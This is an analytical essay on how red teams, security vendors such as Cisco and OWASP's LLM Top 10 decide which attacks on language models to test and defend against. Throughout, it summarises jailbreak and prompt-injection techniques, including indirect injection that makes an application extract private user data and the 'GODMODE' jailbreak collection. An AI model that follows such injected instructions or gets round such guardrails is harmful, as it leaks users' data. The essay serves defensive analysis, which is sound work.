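Anonymous interviews suggest that red teams are less free to pursue the worst harms than Microsoft's account implies. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Most worked for companies, two of them at firms that tested other companies' systems, and five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

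Some red teamers had little say in what they tested. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team checked whether a chatbot would use words from an assigned list, and the team discussed only those words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received between four and five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. Lists like these make it easy to show that a test is complete, but they miss harmful answers that don't contain the listed words.

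Testing also tended to come late. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Serious findings at that stage can delay the product. One tester at an outside firm recalled the boss hinting on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team got into the systems behind a weather prediction product and paused its sensors. Managers ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the problem.

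One manager told testers to avoid methods already documented online because the manager assumed engineers would have fixed those. This rule would exclude almost every attack in the research literature. Eleven of 15 participants had high hopes for automated testing but didn't rely on the available tools, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and China's content rules probably explain some of the keyword lists. Ren and colleagues also excluded people whose work didn't concern harm to users, so the study is more informative about harmful content than about break-ins.

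Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, studied how people make the prompt collections used in such tests. They interviewed 22 people in eight countries, 15 of them PhD students. Ten had reused existing collections, some because earlier papers had done so and it made results comparable. They usually adopted the collection's definition of harm as well. One participant found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same actions reworded.

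Of the 22 participants, 19 tested only single prompts, even though some models that refuse a direct request will comply after a longer conversation. That choice seems to reflect research convention more than judgement about attackers. Because most participants were academics, the study shows what goes into publicly available test material, not how companies use it.

Even the wording of the assignment can affect the result. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for different harms and levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Very broad and very specific instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples of harm had higher success rates, while those with explicit definitions of harm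 had lower ones. The result suggests that automated testing still depends a good deal on what people ask for, though the effect on human testers could be different because the attackers in this study were language models.

### What a team inside the company can do

An in-house team can try attacks that depend on how the parts of a product work together. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in less widely spoken languages to learn about the application's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the application write a program that called those functions and extracted private user data. Testing only the model, or scanning only the ordinary software, would have missed most of this route.

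In-house teams can also look for harms that have no entry in a security catalogue. Microsoft's team held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as users in distress, including some who talked about harming themselves. The scenario had no attacker, and the case study lists no ATLAS number for the method, role-playing. In another case, the team tested an image generator for stereotypes, using prompts that described people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. It sent each prompt 50 times.

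Judging the results can take specialist knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could score simple things such as hate speech but were less reliable in fields like medicine, where the team brought in experts. Human testers also invent methods as they go, and a red team that only worked through a catalogue would lose much of this advantage. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of people who attack language models, identified 35 techniques and described the work as manual and exploratory, according to NVIDIA's summary.

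### Google and NVIDIA

Google's account is similar to Microsoft's in many ways. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) describe adapting relevant research to real products as a key part of the team's job. They warn that some attacks work only in the laboratory, while others that are fairly harmless against a model alone can be catastrophic in a product with access to sensitive data.

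Google's team begins with the attacker, whereas Microsoft's begins with the harm. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that the team defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It then reviews new research and where Google is adding AI, to separate practical attacks from those that are "still too theoretical to execute". Fabian and Rosenblatt don't explain how the team decides which attacks are practical.

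Google's list of simulated attack types was the same in 2026 as in 2023: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and exfiltration (theft, for instance of the model). Google is more willing than Microsoft to keep considering gradient-based attacks. In one of Fabian and Crisp's invented scenarios, an attacker develops an adversarial image on a substitute model to get a forbidden photo past a social network's filter.

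Rules of engagement narrow the choice further. Google's testers may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They may not bribe or threaten anyone or touch real customer data. These limits are sensible, but they exclude some routes a criminal could take, such as breaking into a supplier.

Google's team also uses threat intelligence to choose its exercises, but little is available. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe real attacks on AI as rare so far. In August 2026, Fabian (2026) wrote in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that there was little concrete intelligence on the AI agents criminals were building to carry out attacks, so he predicted the criminals' methods from current trends and advised red teams to build agents that imitate those methods. Even at Google, which has large threat intelligence teams, some of the red team's choices therefore rest on forecasts.

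NVIDIA published its red team's main findings in October 2025 as *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*. After assessing dozens of applications, the team named three problems as the most significant:

- Applications ran code written by a language model without isolating it properly.
- Document stores that the model searched had loose permissions, so the wrong people could read from them or add to them.
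- Chat windows displayed links and images from the model's answers, which could send private data to an attacker's server.

All three are faults in the application around the model, which fits Microsoft's advice to test whole systems. A researcher published the problem with links and images in mid-2023, and NVIDIA was still finding it two years later. Testers who followed the manager's instruction to skip documented attacks would have missed it.

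So Microsoft's approach seems fairly typical of large technology companies, at least by their own published accounts. Those accounts are unlikely to mention pressure to let the defenders win, so they may differ from the interviews partly because the interviewees were freer to speak.

### What companies don't publish

Microsoft published five cases from more than 80 operations but didn't name the products. It also didn't list the attacks that failed or that the team decided not to try. NVIDIA didn't say how many applications had each of the three problems it described. Google's team writes up its results as "attack narratives" for the relevant people at the company.

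Some of this secrecy protects users, because a detailed report on an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Companies also have their reputations to consider. Ren and colleagues found that academic testers reported problems to regulators, while people in industry generally preferred to avoid regulators' attention. Outside researchers have trouble even getting interviews. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 practitioners from industry, and three accepted, compared with 19 of the 60 other people they invited. (With numbers this small, the difference could be chance.)

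Records of failed attacks are the most important information that outsiders lack. If Microsoft's team tried a published attack on 20 products and it never worked, that result would be better evidence for triage than most papers contain, and it could save other companies from testing for the attack. Without such records, customers can't tell whether a product resisted an attack or was never tested against it, and researchers don't learn which of their assumptions fail in practice.

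Feffer and colleagues ask organisations to publish at least the instructions they gave their testers, and argue that the results can't be interpreted without them. The instructions would reveal much less than a full report, and most of them could probably be public without helping an attacker. Some organisations withhold even the instructions to prevent misuse, and others report that they did red teaming without describing the instructions.

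## 2024 to 2026: how security vendors turn papers into detection rules

A company's red team can learn how its own products work, but a security vendor sells the same protection to many companies whose applications it didn't build. The usual product is a guardrail, software that checks a language model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Any new jailbreak paper could describe an attack the guardrail would miss, so the vendor has to decide which papers to test it against.

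The most detailed public account of how a vendor decides comes from Cisco. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) assume that every existing guardrail fails against some attacks, so they treat guardrails like antivirus software, which can't stop everything and depends on fast updates.

### Scoring the night's reading

Every night, Cisco's software collects papers posted in the past 24 hours to three sections of arXiv (AI, security and language), along with security blogs, vulnerability databases and reports from threat intelligence companies. Analysts can add items by hand, and Cisco's own researchers contribute their findings. Vulnerability databases alone would not be enough, because CVE data doesn't capture jailbreaks, training data extraction or model inversion, according to Cisco Talos, the company's general threat research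 group.

The software compares each item with a ranked list of the models and techniques that Cisco most wants to know about. Indirect prompt injection ranks high because of its possible impact and because, according to Swanda and colleagues, attackers often use it. They give no figures for how often. The software then calculates a priority score:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

| Factor | What it measures |
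|---|---|
| *T* | Priority of the attack technique, with the lowest score for techniques not on the list |
| *M* | Priority of the affected models or applications |
| *S* | Credibility of the source |
| *E* | Ease of implementation: how exploitable the models are and how likely attackers are to try, whether a signature could detect the attack, and whether data or code is available |

The result runs from 0 to 5. (The written definition of *T* also mentions affected models, which would count them twice, but in the explanation of the weights, *T* covers only techniques.) Items above a threshold go to an analyst, and the rest go to an archive.

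Source credibility has as much weight as the technique itself, and arXiv gets a low score because its papers aren't peer reviewed and are sometimes theoretical. As an example of Cisco's formula with invented scores, a new jailbreak might get *M* = 5 because it works on a popular model and *E* = 4 because it is fairly easy to carry out.

| Where Cisco finds it | Technique not on the list (*T* = 0) | Technique at the top of the list (*T* = 5) |
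|---|---|---|
| arXiv paper (*S* = 1) | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Trusted security team (*S* = 4) | 2.8 | 4.5 |

With these scores, an unlisted technique can score at most 3.3, even if every other factor is at its maximum. A new kind of attack is therefore at a disadvantage until someone updates the list. Swanda and colleagues chose this deliberately because they can't predict which attacks will appear and prefer those that resemble known ones. Regular reviews of the list and items added by hand partly offset this disadvantage.

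Because of the *E* factor, if two attacks are equally dangerous, the one that is easier to write a rule for gets the higher score. That suits a team whose fastest response is a rule, but it means the score doesn't measure risk alone. The formula has no separate term for whether anyone has used the attack, so real use can raise the score only through the technique's ranking or the estimate of how likely attackers are to try it. The formula also omits the attack success rate, the main result of most papers, although analysts can see it in their queue.

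### Writing a signature

When an analyst opens an item, a language model drafts a report on how the attack works, which models it affects, what skills an attacker needs and how a defender might detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the original source and looks for earlier reports on similar attacks, since Cisco's existing rules may already be enough to detect the new one.

If the attack has a recognisable pattern, a person writes a signature for it in YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to identify malicious files. A YARA rule combines text patterns with logical conditions. For example, one public collection of jailbreak prompts includes requests for the model to reply with "GODMODE" enabled. A rule that looked for that word would catch anyone who pasted in the prompt unchanged, but would also block a customer who used the word to ask about a video game. Requiring a second phrase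 from the same prompt would prevent most of these false alarms. An attacker could still evade the rule by rewording the prompt.

Some published attacks are much easier to detect with signatures than others. BOOST, which Cisco (2024) covered in its July threat roundup, adds end-of-text markers to a harmful prompt. Ordinary users have little reason to type these markers, so a filter can look for them. The Single-Turn Crescendo Attack, from the January 2025 roundup, leads up to a forbidden subject within one prompt and has no obvious fixed string to match.

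The review *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Rule-based guardrails take little computing power and are easy to interpret, but they are poor at catching new jailbreaks that don't match their patterns, and trained classifiers generalise better.

### Testing a rule before release

Cisco tests a new signature in three stages. It first runs the signature over every prompt in its database and compares the results with the previous rules' results. Next, it runs a large collection of prompts through the complete guardrail in a test environment. Finally, it releases the signature to customers gradually, keeping earlier versions in case it has to revert.

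This caution is necessary because attacks make up a small share of normal traffic. Suppose a guardrail checks a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. If it catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts, it raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% still leaves 999 false alarms, slightly more than the correct ones. (These figures are also invented.)

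Checking a rate as low as 0.1% is also difficult, because if 1% of the harmless prompts in the test collection are mislabelled, the labelling errors will outnumber the errors Cisco is trying to measure. Swanda and colleagues therefore consider accurate labels the most important output of their data system. They assign labels by combining judgements from several language models, human reviewers, signatures and the original sources of the data.

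### Training on imitation attacks

Cisco relies on signatures until it can retrain its machine learning detectors, which it expects to recognise variations that a fixed pattern would miss. To create training examples without waiting for enough real attacks, the team writes a plug-in that applies the published technique to a collection of harmful requests. Cisco's red team uses the same software.

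Releasing a retrained detector takes days to weeks, because a new model can start blocking things that the old one allowed. Cisco compares the two models on selected prompts and writes signatures to correct any systematic errors. The new version then runs in "shadow mode", alongside the old one but without affecting customers, before customers gradually move to it.

Cisco collects the guardrail's responses from live use and, where customers allow it, their prompts. Reviewers look at a sample of detections and near misses, chosen by risk, novelty and possible effect on customers. They use what they learn to improve the signatures and plan further training.

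Training on imitations is faster than waiting for real attacks, but the imitations keep the assumptions of the paper they came from. A detector could become very good at recognising the output of Cisco's plug-in but remain poor at recognising what criminals write. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* makes a related criticism of vendors that use a language model to generate attacks against itself. It argues that the attacker and defender then have the same blind spots. Gray Swan competes for the same customers and promotes human red teamers as the better source of data. Its criticism applies only partly to Cisco, which also uses public datasets, customer traffic and human labels.

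### The missing results

Swanda and colleagues describe the system in detail but publish almost no results. They don't say how many items arrive each night, what the threshold is, how many papers become rules, or what the detection and false positive rates are. They cite Hackett and colleagues, who used simple character tricks to get past prominent guardrails up to 100% of the time, but they don't report how Cisco's own guardrail did against the same tricks.

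The most surprising omission is how long the system takes to turn a paper into a detection rule, since it exists to shorten that time. The paper's conclusion says that customer use "has validated the platform's effectiveness" but gives no figures to support this. Another company could copy much of the design from this account but couldn't tell how well it works.

### What the roundups contain

Cisco's public threat roundups give some idea of what its researchers consider important. Five editions, for May, June and July 2024 and January and February 2025, cover 24 findings by my count, and the table shows nine of them. Cisco also published at least one other edition, for August 2024.

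| Edition | Finding | Source | Stated success rate | ATLAS number | Hostile use reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AdvPrompter, a model that writes jailbreak prompts | Paper from Meta | 48–90% against closed models | AML.T0054 | None |
| May 2024 | Flaw in Replicate, a service that runs AI models | Security company Wiz | Not given | AML.T0011.000 | None |
| June 2024 | Sleepy Pickle, which alters a model as it loads | Security company Trail of Bits | Not given | AML.T0011.000, AML.T0018 | None |
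| June 2024 | L1B3RT45, the collection with the "GODMODE" prompts | Public code repository | Not given | AML.T0054 | Prompts are public, but no victim named |
| July 2024 | ChatBug, which abuses the format of chat messages | Academic paper | Up to 100% | AML.T0051 | None |
| January 2025 | Neural Carrier Articles, which hide a request in a harmless text | Academic paper | 21–93% | AML.T0054, AML.T0051.000 | None |
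| February 2025 | Adversarial reasoning, an automated jailbreak | Paper by Cisco and academic researchers | 100% against a DeepSeek model | AML.T0054 | None |
| February 2025 | Flanking Attack, a jailbreak by voice | Academic paper | 67–93% | AML.T0054 | None |
| February 2025 | ToolCommander, which plants malicious tools | Academic paper | Up to 91.67% | AML.T0029, AML.T0053 | None |

None of the 24 entries describes a hostile attack on a named victim. The closest is the L1B3RT45 collection, which anybody can copy. The May 2024 edition covers a serious flaw in a working service, but describes only what attackers could have done with it. Eighteen of the findings come from papers on arXiv, the source that Cisco marks down in its own formula. The roundups are therefore a better guide to recent research than to the threats that pass Cisco's triage.

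The success rates come from the researchers' own tests and aren't comparable. The rate for Neural Carrier Articles ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the model and the request, so giving only the top figure would have been misleading. Some entries are more useful to defenders. The July 2024 edition, for instance, passes on two countermeasures against a jailbreak that uses cipher characters. The 2024 and 2025 editions don't say whether Cisco wrote a rule for any of the attacks.

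The May 2024 edition of Cisco's *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup* included four arXiv papers, three posted in April and one in May. The arXiv paper in the June 2024 edition was posted in May. Cisco therefore took perhaps a month or two to include these papers in its newsletter, but it may write detection rules much faster or slower.

The series doesn't seem to have continued into 2026. In late November, the newest posts on Cisco's page for Adam Swanda, who co-wrote the February 2025 edition, were about other projects, including an open-source one on attacks that agents carry out through many individually permitted steps. But *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, February 2026) still described the pipeline as the way the team turns new threats into protections for AI Defense, Cisco's security product for AI systems.

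### Indicators of compromise for AI

A YARA pattern for a jailbreak prompt is one kind of indicator of compromise. In their March 2026 study for the telecoms company Orange, Krawczyk and colleagues looked for others. Besides the hashes of malicious model files, defenders could record the names of the repositories that hosted the files and the internet addresses the files contacted. More speculative candidates include suspicious model parameters, unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts.

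These indicators currently work best on model files, because some formats can run ordinary malicious code when a user loads them. Cisco's model file scanner inspects several formats and uses ClamAV, a conventional antivirus program, to find known malware. But few examples are known. Krawczyk and colleagues list four hashes from only two repositories, while Chang counted more than 1.9 million models on Hugging Face.

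Krawczyk and colleagues suggest finding altered copies with deep hashing, which converts a model's features into a short string of ones and zeros and gives similar models similar strings. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, so 10110010 and 10110110 have a distance of 1. A defender could search for models whose strings are within a small distance of a known malicious model's string.

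This would help to trace a malicious file that has been modified and uploaded again. It would be much less useful for finding a new backdoor, because a backdoored copy of a popular model may be very close to the harmless original, and so may many legitimate adaptations. Krawczyk and colleagues leave testing such indicators on real AI systems to future work.

An indicator also doesn't show who was behind an attack. In one case the study describes, the security company NSFOCUS examined nine malicious models from one Hugging Face user and investigated four internet addresses. Two of the addresses belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea, and the records had no attack dates for either. Those addresses might have belonged to compromised machines, or the models might have been somebody's experiment.

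The public sources that could supply more indicators have large gaps:

- The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which volunteers contribute to, had 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. One of the two reports from 2025 concerns a model that judged a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country it mentioned. That is a bias problem with no attacker.
- The AI Incident Database has fields for attacker intent and the cause of a failure, but they are optional, and most records leave them empty.
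- Of 11 prompt injection datasets that the security company HiddenLayer assessed, it recommended four, advised caution with two and advised against five. One of the rejected datasets has 602,000 samples and no labels to show which are attacks.

The last problem affects vendors directly, because Cisco's data system takes in every public dataset the team considers relevant. A large but badly labelled dataset could make a detector worse.

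### Why Cisco built its own taxonomy

Of the 24 findings in the roundups, 16 share the ATLAS number for jailbreaks, AML.T0054. They include a voice attack, a cipher, a trick with end markers and a study of how further training weakens a model's restrictions. Each of these attacks calls for a different response, so someone deciding which rules to write needs more specific categories.

In December 2025 Cisco published its own classification. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The five jailbreak subtechniques include obfuscation and the exploitation of tokens, the units in which a model reads text. BOOST would presumably count as token exploitation. The scoring formula took its categories from an earlier version of the classification.

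Amy Chang, who leads the research team, told Axios (*Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI*, 2025) that Cisco had found the existing frameworks "insufficient". Her report criticises ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that use images or sound, and multi-agent systems. It also objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and doesn't prescribe controls.

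Some of this is fair, but the report's comparison table overstates the case. It marks ATLAS "No" for attacks on multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents three months earlier. In its own February 2025 roundup, Cisco had filed ToolCommander, an attack on a model's tools, under the ATLAS number for compromised plug-ins. Cisco had also given the voice jailbreak an ATLAS number, though only the general one.

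Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" in all seven rows of the table. This was almost inevitable, because several of the rows match the framework's own design principles. Cisco also admits that its first release doesn't fully link objectives to controls, which is one of the faults it finds in ATLAS.

Relying on documented attacks arguably helps with triage. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* says its framework also covers feasible threats that nobody has observed outside research. The framework's published list of techniques doesn't mark these, whereas ATLAS has graded its techniques by evidence since September 2025.

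Cisco's broader scope also fits what it sells. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech, profanity and unauthorised medical advice. A model might produce these with or without an attacker, so they belong naturally in a guardrail product that filters content, but less obviously in a catalogue of attacks.

The technique numbers, which are meant to let different teams refer to the same attack, have been inconsistent. In the body of the December report, technique 1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection, but in the appendix it is goal manipulation. Chang's February 2026 slides and the report also use different numbers for tool shadowing, in which a malicious tool takes the place of a legitimate one.

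Cisco links its categories to those of ATLAS, OWASP and NIST, so a customer can use more than one framework. It also describes itself as a co-author of all three organisations' frameworks. That makes its criticism better informed, but it also means Cisco had some opportunity to fix the problems while helping to write them.

### Selling protection and seeing attacks

Cisco profits when companies worry about the attacks it publicises. The 2024 roundups end with an invitation to try AI Defense, and one of the two people who signed the February 2025 edition was a product marketing manager. Info-Tech Research Group, an analyst firm, reports that Cisco offers a free version of its red-teaming tool to attract future customers and ranks models on a public leaderboard built on its own taxonomy. A company could come to rely on Cisco to define the threats, test for them and sell the defences.

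Many vendors combine testing and protection in this way. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, describes how they use automated red teaming to find failures in a customer's model, then offer guardrails to fix them. He admits that his example of the sales process is partly speculative. The test is likely to find something, because models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, so a failed test alone is weak evidence that the customer needs the product. (Similar doubts arise about OWASP's lists, which security vendors sponsor.)

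But a vendor also has commercial reasons to be selective. Every unnecessary rule takes up analysts' time and risks blocking legitimate users, who will complain. This may explain why Cisco's formula gives lower scores to the arXiv papers that fill its roundups. A dramatic success rate suits a newsletter, but a rule based on it has to run on customers' traffic without causing trouble. So vendors are probably stricter when they triage papers privately than their public output suggests.

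Vendors also have data on attacks that academics lack. A university researcher can measure how often a jailbreak works on a test set but can't tell how often anyone tries it on a bank's chatbot. Cisco could estimate this from its customers' traffic, at least for attacks that its guardrail detects. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* similarly argues that misuse reports from model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI are marketing but contain evidence that nobody else could have collected.

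Cisco's roundups contain no such evidence. Other defenders would learn more about how often attacks occur from a count of each signature's matches, with an estimate of the false alarms, than from all the success rates in the five editions. The count would also show Cisco's competitors and customers which rules never catch anything.

Zenity, the agent security company that helped MITRE expand ATLAS, has called for research to concentrate on active attackers. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Zenity Labs researchers complain that the field is "mainly observing ourselves" and lacks insight into how attackers target AI systems in practice. Cisco's pipeline, by contrast, starts largely with published findings and generates its own examples.

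Small developers have less access to attack data than commercial vendors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that no single installation sees enough attacks to recognise new patterns quickly, and that commercial vendors keep their attack catalogues to themselves. Open-source developers must therefore let their tools fall behind or accept contributions from strangers. The paper describes a shared feed for an open-source detector, prompt-shield, with digital signatures so that users can check who published each update. According to the paper, no similar feed was known for language model security.

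Sharing customers' prompts would raise privacy problems, which *BinaryShield* (2025) tries to solve with fingerprints that services can exchange instead. Chang and colleagues propose extending STIX and TAXII, the standard format and delivery system for conventional threat intelligence, to carry details of prompt injections and poisoned models. Companies could then use systems they already have, but vendors would still have to agree to give away data that helps them sell their products.

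## 2023 to 2026: how OWASP ranks risks, first by vote and then against incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks risks by vote and publishes the result, whereas vendors decide privately which attacks to defend against. OWASP's LLM Top 10 follows the pattern of its older list for web applications. Each entry describes a risk, with attack scenarios and mitigations, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

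An OWASP entry is much broader than an ATLAS technique, so new research often illustrates a risk that is already listed. For example, the 2026 entry on prompt injection cites 2025 work by Invariant Labs, a security company. An attacker plants text in a support ticket or similar channel, and a user's language model acts on it with permissions the attacker doesn't have. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes the passage. Prompt injection had already topped two editions by then, so this research made the entry more concrete but can't explain why it reached the top.

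### Two editions by vote

The 2023 and 2025 editions relied on hundreds of practitioners, who discussed the risks and voted on them. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began. That would have left OWASP with few or no incidents to count at that stage.

The table shows each risk's rank in the three editions, using the 2026 names. Several entries had narrower names and definitions in the 2023 edition, which CrowdStrike goes through category by category.

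| Risk | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model follows an attacker's instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is unsafe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
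| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data or the model | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Outsiders learn the model's hidden instructions | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document store that the model searches has flaws | – | 8 | 9 |
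| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | Add-on tools accept unsafe input | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | Someone steals or copies the model | 10 | – | – |

OWASP ranked model theft last in 2023 and dropped its separate entry in the 2025 edition. Five years earlier, it had come second among 11 attacks in Microsoft's interviews. The change is probably because many companies that use the list rent access to someone else's language model and have no model of their own to steal.

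Model theft is now part of unbounded consumption, which includes cloning a model through its answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. But that entry rose in 2026 mainly because of computing bills, so a company that trained its own model can no longer tell from the ranking how seriously voters take theft.

Opinion changed a lot between the first two editions. Sensitive information disclosure rose four places, and the entry on exhausting a system's resources fell six. Some of this movement may come from new definitions, since the resources entry originally covered only denial of service (making a system unavailable). Improper output handling had already dropped from second to fifth before OWASP used any incident data.

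### A separate list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Under the guidance in the 2026 LLM list, the LLM list applies to a model that works as a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies to a model that acts on its own, with tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems.

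The two rankings overlap. Excessive agency concerns models with tools, yet it remains on the LLM list, and it rose to third mainly because of agents. If an assistant deletes a customer's files, the incident could count towards either ranking. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* recommends sorting a company's AI components by whether they can call tools, whether they remember earlier sessions, and what they can change. This seems more practical than deciding whether a product is an agent.

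### What OWASP counted in 2026

The third edition came out at the start of August 2026. It grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. Some readers probably missed it, because on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest (Eric, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, 2026).

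The project changed its ranking method by adding recorded vulnerabilities and harms to the practitioners' vote. It collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, built classifiers to read them, and identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort by type of risk. The vote has three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking, and the sorted records have one-quarter.

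OWASP describes its data as "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". The data includes entries from vulnerability databases, which normally record flaws whether or not anyone exploited them, and from harm databases, which record reports of damage whether or not there was an attacker, so neither 7,714 nor 6,639 is a count of attacks.

Wilson's description to ReversingLabs leaves out the names of the databases, the number of records from each, and how often the classifiers were wrong. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a detailed account from a security testing company, leaves these out too. This information matters because classifier errors and the kinds of incidents a database tends to record can both change a risk's rank.

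The project leads gave the vote more weight because they consider the list a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' collective judgment. They gave the data a quarter of the weight because that was enough to move an entry by "a tier" if opinion and evidence were far apart.

### Why prompt injection still came first

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have ranked outside the top ten on the incident records alone. This implies that OWASP sorted the records into at least 11 categories.

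The simplest way to combine the rankings would be to average them, with the lowest score winning. Prompt injection would then score at best

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Citadelo reports that the vote and the records fully agreed on it. If it ranked second in both, its score would be 2.0 and it would take first place. A risk ranked third in both would also beat prompt injection. Prompt injection would stay ahead of a risk ranked second in both only if the vote had more than 90% of the weight.

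Other combinations of ranks would be consistent with a simple average, but they are far-fetched. The risks that came second, third and fourth in the vote would have to rank ninth or lower, sixth or lower, and third or lower in the records, respectively. That is hard to reconcile with two sources that agreed about a risk near the top, so OWASP almost certainly didn't just average the ranks.

Averaging underlying scores could produce the published order, because scores preserve the size of a lead. Suppose each risk has a vote score and an incident score between 0 and 100. The vote counts three times as much as the incidents, so prompt injection beats a rival if

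its lead in the vote > its deficit in the incidents / 3.

For example, 20% of the records might concern sensitive information disclosure and 2% prompt injection. If the incident score is the percentage of records, prompt injection trails by 18 points and needs a lead of just over 6 points in the vote to rank higher. If the most common category instead automatically gets 100 points, the same records might give scores of 100 and 10, and prompt injection would need a lead of more than 30. The choice of scale can therefore matter as much as the 75/25 split.

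Editorial judgment may also explain why prompt injection ranks first. Citadelo attributes the ranking to expert opinion, which might mean only that the vote had more weight. Invicti attributes it mainly to OWASP's belief that good defences keep prompt injection out of the records, so the project leads may have discounted the low count. However, ReversingLabs reports that the leads said the balance between vote and data determines every final rank.

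That explanation suggests weighted scores rather than a special decision to protect prompt injection. However, the comment about moving an entry by a tier might refer to a rule about bands of risks instead of continuous scores. All three companies give the weights but no formula, so weighted scores are the most likely explanation on their evidence, but not certain.

Changes in rank since the last edition don't isolate the effect of the new data either. Unbounded consumption rose four places, more than any other risk, and Mend.io attributes this to the vote. Excessive agency rose three, and there the vote and the records agreed. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected in ReversingLabs's article that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults. His objection may be a reason to choose a different remedy, but it doesn't show that excessive permissions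 cause less damage than OWASP thinks.

A low rank can also mislead. Improper output handling fell to last place even though OWASP widened the entry to cover programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer. Less than a year earlier, NVIDIA's red team had named this kind of link fetching among its three most significant findings. Another of the three, loose permissions on document stores, fits the entry in ninth place. A team that only had time for OWASP's top five could easily miss both problems.

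### Testing the "defense effect"

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to a "defense effect". It argues that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

The count can't establish that. It depends on at least five things:

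records = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share published × share labelled correctly.

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts. If 0.1% succeed and half of the successes end up in the records under the right label, there will be 50 records. If 10% succeed and only 0.5% of the successes end up there, there will also be 50. The first case has 100 successful attacks and the second has 10,000. (All these figures are invented.)

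If good defences are keeping prompt injections out of the incident records, they probably do so mostly by limiting the damage after the model has been fooled. OWASP itself tells developers to assume that the model will be fooled, which makes it hard to believe that defences work mainly by preventing this. Wilson now compares prompt injection to death and taxes, and he thinks attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues also showed that determined attackers could get past published defences.

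Sensitive information disclosure raises another doubt, because it ranked as high in the incident records as in the vote, even though companies also spend heavily on protecting private data. OWASP would need to explain why strong defences hide one risk from the incident records so much more than the other.

#### Under-reporting

A company has little reason to announce that a stranger's email made its AI assistant forward private files, and it may not know that it happened. None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. But under-reporting lowers a risk's rank only if it affects that risk more than others, so if 90% of the incidents in every category go unreported, the order stays the same.

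Prompt injection might well be underreported more than most risks. A customer can see that their file has leaked, but the injected sentence that caused the leak may exist only in a log that nobody has read. If the injection did no damage, outsiders may have nothing to report.

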